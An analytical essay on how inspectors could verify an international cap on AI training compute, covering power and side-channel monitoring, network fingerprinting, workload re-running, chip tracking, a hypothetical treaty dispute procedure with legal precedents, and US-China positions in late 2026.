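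Nobody has shown that the best figure holds for a whole data centre. If it did, a site with 100,000 chips and a top speed of 10^20 operations a second could still hide work equal to 5.9% of that speed. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take about two days and 10^26 would take more than six months. A power meter could therefore help verify a high cap but would be nearly useless for a low one.

### Recognising training from its rhythm

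A power meter is more useful for checking a site that has promised not to train at all. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference has no such cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the main power supply that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of unhidden training runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle worked. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

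In small training experiments, a model using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computation to become equally good. If the same increase applied to large models, the 1,000 chips above would need between 56 and 106 days instead of 29. The main weakness is that the power readings did not come from a real data centre. Other computing jobs with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

Sensors closer to the chip pick up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to their software. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%.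 One of these, which trains only a small part of the model and mixes this with inference, reduced detection to between 48% and 88%. Detection recovered to at least 98% when they also looked for the short dip in power during a model update.

The probe's main advantage over the sensors already inside the chip is that it belongs to the inspector. Software under the operator's control reads those internal sensors and could invent the results or replay old ones. But a sensitive probe also picks up secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and even users' text. Inspectors should prefer the slow meter where it is good enough.

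In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of measurement differently. Inspectors record the GPU's supply current once during the declared work and later look for anything different, so they do not have to predict how an operator might disguise training. On one H200 with a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

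An operator can defeat this monitor by cheating while inspectors make the recordings that set its alarm level. In Kimpson's test, mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of these recordings caused the monitor to miss the best-hidden training run. The monitor still recognised ordinary training and raised no suspicious alarms, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor with disguised training.

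### Fingerprinting the network traffic

Inspectors could also watch what enters and leaves through the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
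3. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same output.

Random checks are efficient here too. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. The gateway also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and changes its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, and the operator can monitor the inspectors' line through a passive optical splitter to check that they receive only hashes.

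The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building but does not stop the work. An employee could carry a model out on a disk unless guards searched everyone. A military that used its model inside the same data centre would not need to move it out. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a finished device, and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

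A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips that communicate quickly with each other but slowly with the rest. Such a group can still answer users in text, but it cannot exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. States would have to write the limit on connection speed into the treaty, because inspectors who could set it would be regulating the data centre.

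### Workload records and re-running

Next, the operator shows inspectors a register of every job its chips have done, to demonstrate that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. To prove that the entries are true, the operator also stores the code, the data and regular copies of each model in training.

Inspectors pick at random one of the copies of the model saved during training, repeat the training from there on trusted machines and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two match, the declared training almost certainly happened. The inspectors also learn how many operations the training took and can add them up for the whole run. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its computation.

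A match doesn't prove that nothing else happened. An operator could run a job efficiently, report that it took twice as long and use the rest of the time for secret training. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast an honest operator could have done the work. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with code and data that an operator designs to pass a partial re-run. Different machines may round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to allow small deviations. An operator could hide information in those deviations.

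Re-running a workload exposes the operator's most valuable secrets, because the model, the code and the data must all go into the trusted machines. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that releases only the result of the check. Nobody has built one, and each rival would have to trust that it leaks nothing to the other and cannot produce a false result.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post in an online forum, gives an idea of how strict such checks must be at a site that may only run inference. To be confident that they would slow down training substantially, its author wants at least one of these conditions to hold:

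- the operator proves what more than 95% of the computation or memory was doing;
- the chips' memory is wiped every few minutes, so that training cannot keep its progress;
- re-running the outputs leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

### Checks built into the hardware

A chip that recorded its own work reliably would make most of these indirect measurements unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and software can interfere with them. A safer design adds a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

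The difficult part is deciding who may build the processor. China would suspect a hidden weakness in an American one, and the United States in a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting one processor from each side in the device and locking it if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 of all devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device. Testing about three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

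Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. During that time, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the meters. Ansari also argues that states should ask for hardware that makes tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than insist on hardware that nobody can tamper with.

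### Finding undeclared sites

The checks described so far assume that inspectors know where the site is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that searching for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size could run about 10,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in three days or 10^26 in less than ten months. With 1,000 H100s, 10^24 operations would take 29 days, but the chips would use only about a megawatt and fit in an ordinary building.

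Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. The supply chain depends on TSMC, three companies that make fast memory, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these few factories could register every new chip and follow it to a declared site. This would reveal each customer's purchases, which companies and armies like to keep secret. A smuggler could still divert a shipment, but its serial numbers would be missing from every declared site.

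Tracking new chips does not find the ones already sold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of them, but the data centres it had located held only 15%. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and access to sales records could find more. But if even 1% of those 3.36 million chips were held secretly, that would be enough for more than 30 clusters of 1,000 chips.

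Distance between data centres is less of an obstacle to cheating than it used to be. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each may be able to train one model together. Inspectors would then have to cover many medium-sized data centres, and add up the computing done there, to be sure that none contributed to a forbidden run.

Inspectors may also learn about a secret project from the engineers who work on it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and nearly ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal or frightened those people are. A programme that worked in California could fail in a country where the state can punish a whistleblower's family.

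Intelligence agencies can search without permission, but an international body that employed spies would lose the trust it depends on. Aarne and Petrie expect states to pass their agencies' findings to the body, as they do with findings about nuclear activities. Baker and colleagues note that such evidence is hard for outsiders to check, and an agency may refuse to explain where it came from. The body can still use a tip to choose where to ask for a visit. Inspectors could then look for chips, power lines and cooling equipment, within the usual limits of managed access. A host can delete records in minutes but would need longer to remove 125 servers and their cooling system without leaving traces.

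### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation for a given ability to a third every year, as in the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, a secret project that wants to match today's run of 10^26 FLOP within 96 days needs fewer and fewer chips:

| Years from now | Chips needed | Power | Checks to find them missing from a site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
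| 0 | 30,000 | 30 megawatts | About 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 30 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts | About 90 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts | About 270 |
| 4 | 370 | 0.4 megawatts | About 810 |

The checks use the earlier formula with a 5% chance of missing the theft. They remain manageable even after four years, but satellites could stop detecting the project after about one. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view and means that a state should register existing chips early, while a useful secret project still needs many of them.

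Fixed thresholds can also become too strict. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI law applies special duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even though training runs keep growing. Some experts have proposed raising the threshold to 10^26. A fixed threshold may therefore burden ordinary models and miss dangerous ones that need less computation.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A cap on training does not cover this because it requires no new training run. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to address algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one does not cancel out limits on another. Inspectors would then have to monitor research, which leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre.

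### Four assessments of what is ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research advances. For example, the power measurements on the A100 were weak evidence without the re-running that is supposed to accompany them.

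Harack and colleagues assume harder conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spies use the same kinds of chips for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. Even then, they expect rules on data centres to be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are optimistic partly because they focus more narrowly on very large projects, which are easier to find.

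Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of development, but they stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector in the server room needs no cryptography to see that half the chips are switched off. This makes an early agreement possible but politically difficult, because the tools meant to spare the host such visits are the least developed.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the example above, visits and interviews are oversight-based, re-running is proof-based, and meters, taps and special chips are infrastructure-based. Shih and colleagues see the three as complementary and at different stages of maturity, and want the two countries to study them in a way that both can trust, in consultation with governments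 and industry. This is more cautious than a treaty proposal, but it suits the evidence, since most tests so far have involved a single chip or a simulation.

Larger trials have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that re-runs work and taps the network on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team also publishes its failures. Both are the companies' own projects, and neither has yet shown that its methods work on 100,000 chips against a hostile state. On-chip meters, the trusted data centre for re-running work and the complete network gateway are not ready for a treaty. Inspectors could start counting chips, watching cameras and interviewing staff much sooner.

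### How much should inspectors see?

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need not wait for better technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and job records, question employees and examine the hardware, but they would have no power to run anything. Choussat and Khoja point out that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the evidence exists.

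Such inspectors would learn much more than those who only measure power. They could see whether AI systems were designing their successors, or whether a company was improving its models after the main training run. But each country would also show its rival how it builds AI. Choussat and Khoja answer that this would change little, because spies, hackers and departing employees already leak these secrets.

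Their answer is plausible for trade secrets, though a company that leaks some of them may still want to protect the rest. It is much weaker for military work, which states guard better and would also have to open to inspectors if the cap applied to it. Choussat and Khoja also suggest that a country that is refused access could sabotage its rival's training runs by poisoning the data or attacking the chips. Inspectors who had spent a year reading the rival's code would know how to do that, so a state may reasonably fear that the inspectors it admits will later help attack it.

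Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, warns in War on the Rocks that even narrow data can reveal too much. Regular reports on how many chips are in use may show how often a laboratory starts experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine this data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. It can also store the data until better AI extracts more from it, so the host has to consider what the data might reveal years later.

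Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the test-ban talks, but Daley thinks AI makes it worse over time. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The other side becomes less certain and demands more data, encouraged by domestic critics who treat every imaginable trick as proof that the treaty can't be verified. More access then increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis can help inspectors detect cheating and still make agreement harder, because it also helps spies.

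Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the wider economy. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold unrelated commercial secrets. Data centres fall between the two. Large ones are easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

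Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying on a promise that they ignored everything else. The network gateway does this to a limited extent, because the operator sees every hash that leaves. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a complete system facing a hostile state. Daley also recommends joint tests before negotiations begin. Seismologists spent two decades on similar tests for the test-ban treaty, but AI negotiators would have to move much faster.

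Choussat and Khoja are probably right that wide access could verify more today than any device. However, a state would accept such access only if it feared unchecked AI more than exposing itself to its rival, and neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it does. A high cap could ease this problem for a while, because inspectors can check a cap of 10^26 FLOP with coarse meters, chip counts and satellites, whereas a cap of 10^24 FLOP requires them to account for nearly every job. But as algorithms improve, keeping the same protection means lowering the cap and letting foreign inspectors see more each year.

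## Deciding a dispute over a data centre and acting on the decision

Meters and records are useful only if somebody can reach a decision before a forbidden training run ends. Take a hypothetical treaty that caps each run at 10^26 FLOP, and a declared data centre with 100,000 chips. The operator's register for the past 30 days lists 40 million chip-hours of work and 32 million chip-hours of idleness. If a working chip and its cooling draw 1 kilowatt and an idle chip 0.3, the site should have used

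(40 million × 1 kWh) + (32 million × 0.3 kWh) = 49.6 million kWh

The meter shows 67.1 million kilowatt-hours. A chip that is working while the register lists it as idle uses an extra 0.7 kilowatt-hours each hour, so the gap of 17.5 million kilowatt-hours corresponds to 25 million hidden chip-hours. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about a third of the cap. If it all belongs to one training run, that run will pass the cap on day 83, which is 53 days after the inspectors notice the gap.

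### From a meter reading to a ruling

No treaty contains the procedure that follows. Its deadlines are illustrative, but most of its parts come from agreements and drafts described earlier.

**Clarification.** On day 30 the head of the inspectorate asks the host government to explain the gap within five days. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty meter, a hot month that required more cooling, or computations that needed more energy than usual. The host must now keep all its job records and give the inspectors hashes of them, so that it can't alter them unnoticed. The host replies that the unlisted jobs belong to its armed forces and are secret. This narrows the dispute, because the host has admitted that the chips were working and that its register is incomplete.

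The host has two days to admit a team, which may stay for five. Inspections use managed access, as under the nuclear Additional Protocol: the host decides what is sensitive, and the inspectors decide which checks they need. The host covers screens and withholds the military code. The inspectors count chips, test the meter, trace the cables and seal a copy of the job records, which stays on the site. The host can still refuse entry, so the treaty should make refusal a breach in its own right.

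**A technical finding.** Three engineers then have ten days to report on the facts. The host picks one, the inspectorate picks another, and the third is drawn by lot from a standing list. If the host doesn't pick anyone within a day, its engineer is also drawn by lot. In this example, the engineers find that the meter is accurate, that cooling cannot explain the gap, and that power use rose and fell as it does in training. They cannot tell whether the chips were used for one training run or several.

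Good engineers would be expensive. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body could more easily afford to hire such engineers for ten days than permanently. Finding neutral experts would also be difficult. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggests recruiting verifiers from countries such as Australia, which have no leading AI companies to favour and no use for a rival's secrets. It concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral, so an Australian would be better suited to serving on a mixed panel than to being its deciding member.

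The engineers have not found a breach of the cap, because the hidden work is still below it. Three arbitrators from a standing pool have 30 days to decide the remaining questions, which are legal ones about whether a state may leave military jobs out of its register and whether the cap applies to those jobs. They would probably rule that the host may hide what a military job computes but not how much computing it uses, since otherwise any state could escape the cap by calling its training runs military.

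The ruling comes on day 82. The host then has a week to correct its register and show that no run has passed the cap. If it does not, each of the other states may suspend benefits that the treaty lists in advance. They don't need a vote, so the host and its allies cannot block the suspension.

| Step | Days | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 30 to 35 | Head of the inspectorate | Nobody, but the host may answer badly |
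| Managed access | 35 to 42 | Inspectors on the checks, host on what is secret | The host, by a refusal that is itself a breach |
| Technical finding | 42 to 52 | Three engineers, by majority | Nobody, if a lot fills empty seats |
| Arbitration | 52 to 82 | Three arbitrators, by majority | Nobody, if the pool is already full |
| Consequences | From 89 | Each government for itself | Nobody, but every government may choose to do nothing |

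If the unlisted jobs were one training run, that run passed the cap on day 83, before anyone could respond to the ruling. Weekly meter readings would have revealed the gap on day 7, 23 days sooner. The same procedure would be too slow for a low cap such as 10^24 FLOP, because it takes 52 days and 1,000 chips can perform that much computation in 29.

### Thirty days is very fast

States have rarely received a ruling so quickly. In the *Wimbledon* case the two sides agreed on the facts, but the judgment still came seven months after the application. The judges heard the parties on five days in early July 1923 and took another 38 days to decide. Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 over its support for armed rebels and other hostile acts, and the International Court of Justice gave its judgment more than 26 months later (*Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and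 against Nicaragua*, 1986). The chips in the example could have finished nine runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The Indus cases over Baglihar and Kishenganga took about as long or longer.

A compute tribunal could save time because its pool would already exist, the engineers would have settled most of the facts, and it would have only one or two narrow questions to answer. But it would have 30 days for the whole case, and the *Wimbledon* judges needed longer than that after their last hearing, so drafters should assume some rulings will be late.

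Money can make up for some delays. The governments that sued over the *Wimbledon* asked for about 174,000 francs, which could adequately cover the cost of a late ship, but no payment would reverse the training of a dangerous model.

The arbitrators therefore need the power to order interim measures within two or three days of a request, even while the inspection is under way. They could tell the host to stop the unlisted jobs until it explains them. An innocent host can resume training from the last saved copy of its model, so it mostly loses time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a month's pause would cost it about $50 million. The treaty could require an accuser to pay this if the accusation was reckless. The order should not apply to the host's other work, because a military may be using finished models for air defence, and stopping them could endanger lives.

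The arbitrators, not the inspectors, should issue the order, so that verification does not turn into control. Neither could force the host to obey. Russia continues to attack Ukraine in violation of an International Court of Justice order, as the Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) notes, and India ignores the order about concrete at Ratle. But compliance with an order to pause is easy to check, since the meter would show within hours whether the chips had stopped. A host that kept them running would give other governments a clear reason to act well before day 83.

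### Inspections that nobody has to request

In the example, the inspectorate starts the process, so no state has to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with arms control data at Uppsala University, go further and propose a global network to collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of rented computing. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power.

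That explanation is plausible, but the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot confirm it, because no member requested a challenge inspection in 25 years. A clearer advantage of an automatic trigger is that a host is less insulted by a visit required by a formula than by one based on suspicion. The IAEA, for example, came to regard special inspections as confrontational.

The main problem is false alarms:

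false alarms per year = sites × checks per site × false-alarm rate

With 200 sites, monthly checks and a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would make 24 needless visits a year. If one site cheated and they always caught it, one visit in 25 would find cheating. Daily checks at the same rate would cause 730 false alarms a year. Reducing that to 24 would require a rate of about 0.03%, and nobody has shown that power meters can achieve this in working data centres.

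An anomaly should trigger a request for clarification, and an inspection only if the answer is late or inadequate. The treaty itself should contain the formula for this trigger, so that experts don't make the rules. Even a good trigger depends on data about the site, so it does little to find undeclared sites, and it cannot force a host to admit inspectors.

### When an inspection would infringe sovereignty

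The host might argue that no state can give up its right to military secrets in advance. Germany made a similar argument about neutrality before the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1923. It said that a neutral's rights in wartime were an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it neither could nor intended to renounce them beforehand. The judges answered that making a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty, and that the clause on the Kiel Canal clearly covered wartime. They also cited the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted permanent limits of this kind.

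The host could get more help from the judges' rule that a court should read unclear limits on sovereignty narrowly, though not so narrowly as to "destroy what has been clearly granted". Schücking (1923), the German judge, dissented, regarding the duty to keep the canal open as a burden on German territory that should limit the state's sovereignty as little as possible. A compute treaty that does not mention military chips would likely lead to the same kind of dispute. If the treaty states that its cap covers them, the host would have little basis for arguing that they are exempt.

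The weakness of the *Wimbledon* reasoning is that it would justify almost any treaty. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a paper on the case, argues that the judges got around the tension between sovereignty and international rules. They explained why a state may bind itself, but not how much it can give up before its independence becomes a formality. Whether a state stays independent under a treaty therefore depends largely on whether it agreed freely, whether inspectors stay within the agreement and whether it can leave.

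The rule against intervention protects states that have not agreed to the treaty. In the Nicaragua case the judges held that a state may not interfere in another's internal or external affairs by coercing that state over a matter it may decide freely. A treaty member is no longer free to decide whether inspectors may count its declared chips, so the count is not an intervention. Hacking a non-member's data centre to slow its training would very probably be one. Refusing to sell chips is different, because the judges found that American trade restrictions on Nicaragua did not break the rule.

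The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw if the treaty provides for it or all the other parties agree. Otherwise, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give a year's notice. A right to withdraw makes consent more meaningful, since a state that comes to regret the bargain can leave, but it also helps a state that cheats. If the host gave notice on day 31, the three months required by the NPT would keep it bound only until about a month after the ruling. A year's notice would give the other states more time to respond.

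### Military chips, private owners and dependent states

Military compute is a simple legal problem but a very hard political one. States have accepted inspections of weapons sites before, and they can accept inspections of military chips too. If they exempt their armed forces instead, inspectors break no rule by staying out, but the cap then applies only to developers without connections in the defence ministry. A compromise would include military chips in the national count and require the host to report their total computation, but not what it was used for.

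Hosts have good reason to fear an inspection report that says which building does military work, because it could serve as a target list. In June 2026 attackers struck data centres in the Gulf because the centres supported one side's military operations, and the outages spread to banking and transport in neighbouring countries that were not at war. Stauffacher uses these strikes to show how the line between civilian and military computing is disappearing. The inspection report should go to the engineers and arbitrators, not to every member government.

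Private companies would not sign the treaty. Under international law their government's consent is enough, but the government may need new domestic laws to give inspectors access, as with the Additional Protocol. A company that loses secrets may have a claim against its own government, and a domestic court may delay a search. The treaty should therefore require each state to pass these laws before the treaty enters into force. Malaysia's consent would cover an American company's site in Malaysia, although the US government would certainly object if inspectors learned American secrets there.

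International law may also give governments some duties without a new treaty. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, in response to warnings from heads of technology companies. An article in Just Security on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, describes one possible basis for such efforts. States arguably must take care when they allow people to develop and deploy these agents on their territory. A neighbouring state could use this duty to demand an explanation of a dangerous project inside a private company, but not to send inspectors, so verification would still require a treaty.

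States that depend on foreign chips have the least freedom to refuse. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. An adviser to AI companies said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that firms with Chinese links should expect new projects to be delayed by months. If the United States offered these countries exemptions for joining a compute treaty, most would find it hard to refuse.

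### Consent under pressure

Such pressure would not make the treaty void, so a state that signed to keep its chip supply would still be legally bound. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter. During the negotiations on the Convention, a group of mostly developing states wanted economic and political pressure to count as force too, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

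A useful test of whether a state's consent deserves respect is to compare its position if it refuses with its position before the offer. If a supplier offers extra chips to states that join, a state that declines loses nothing. If the supplier stops selling to states that stay out, they lose a trade they had relied on, though the supplier usually has no duty to continue it. Cutting off rented computing that hospitals and banks already use is much closer to extortion.

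It also matters whether the supplier accepts the same cap. An exporter that submits its own data centres to inspection can say that it is asking for a common rule, but one that exempts itself is using its position to hold others back, which was India's complaint about nuclear safeguards in 1960. A state that agrees to a cap its supplier has not accepted will probably look for other suppliers and leave when it finds them.

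### What governments could do about a breach

If the host in the example ignores the ruling, the easiest response is for the body to publish the engineers' finding and the arbitrators' decision, with secrets removed. Publication helps governments that want to act persuade hesitant ones, but it has little effect on a government that believes its new model will give it a lasting advantage.

The Vienna Convention lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. The lawyers who drafted this rule had disarmament treaties in mind. But suspending the compute cap would end it, so states would do better to suspend other benefits first, such as shared research or access to a common computing centre.

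Withholding chips would hurt more, at least if the state cannot make its own, but it would work slowly because the 100,000 chips in the example would keep running. Withholding services works immediately, but only against a state that rents its computing from abroad. Suppliers are also vulnerable to retaliation. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures to the American chip rules in November, when its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

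The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state. It needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States and China could therefore each veto sanctions against themselves. In 1986, Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment it had won against the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

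Force is the remaining possibility. The UN Charter allows it in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. Some proposed treaties would have members consent in advance to strikes on their data centres, but a treaty cannot override the Charter, and it is doubtful that earlier consent would justify bombing a state that now objects. Using force against a nuclear power would risk a disaster much worse than most breaches of a compute cap.

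| Means | Who decides | Where it is weak | Power the body itself needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The body | Governments that expect a large gain from cheating | To publish findings and rulings |
| Suspension of treaty benefits | Each member state | States that receive few benefits | To rule that the conditions for suspension exist |
| Withheld chips or services | States that supply them | States with their own chips | None |
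| Security Council sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Permanent members and their friends | To refer a case |
| Force | States | Nuclear powers; usually unlawful | None |

The body would therefore need to publish, refer and rule, and its arbitrators would need to issue interim orders. They could do this without an army, a stock of chips or an off switch inside anyone's data centre. But governments would have to decide beforehand what they will do after a ruling, because they won't have time to negotiate between day 82 and day 83.

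### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, with France in the chair. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international safeguards, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most capable models. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, promised to use Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards.

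The United States disagreed. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting. A consensus rule would give every state a veto over each step in the example.

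President Trump rejected regulation again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" in place of "robust". Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for a narrow deal with China. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

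His administration still regulates compute abroad. The rule of 16 November licenses computing located overseas, although the Commerce Department's lawyers had once concluded that it had no power to do so, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at an American research institute, told Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The rule also requires data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Governments are thus starting to collect, for national purposes, much the same records that inspectors would need.

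After the September summit, the White House also announced that the United States and China would hold another high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026) thinks a global agreement could take years and emergency channels may be the most states can agree on for now. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis.

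Even a willing government would struggle with the first step of the example. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that few officials in either country have both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act. The American centre that evaluates models depends on voluntary agreements with companies, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator. Diplomats and security officials opened an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The new incident channel could carry a question about a suspicious data centre, but each government would first have to give some office the knowledge and authority to answer it within five days.
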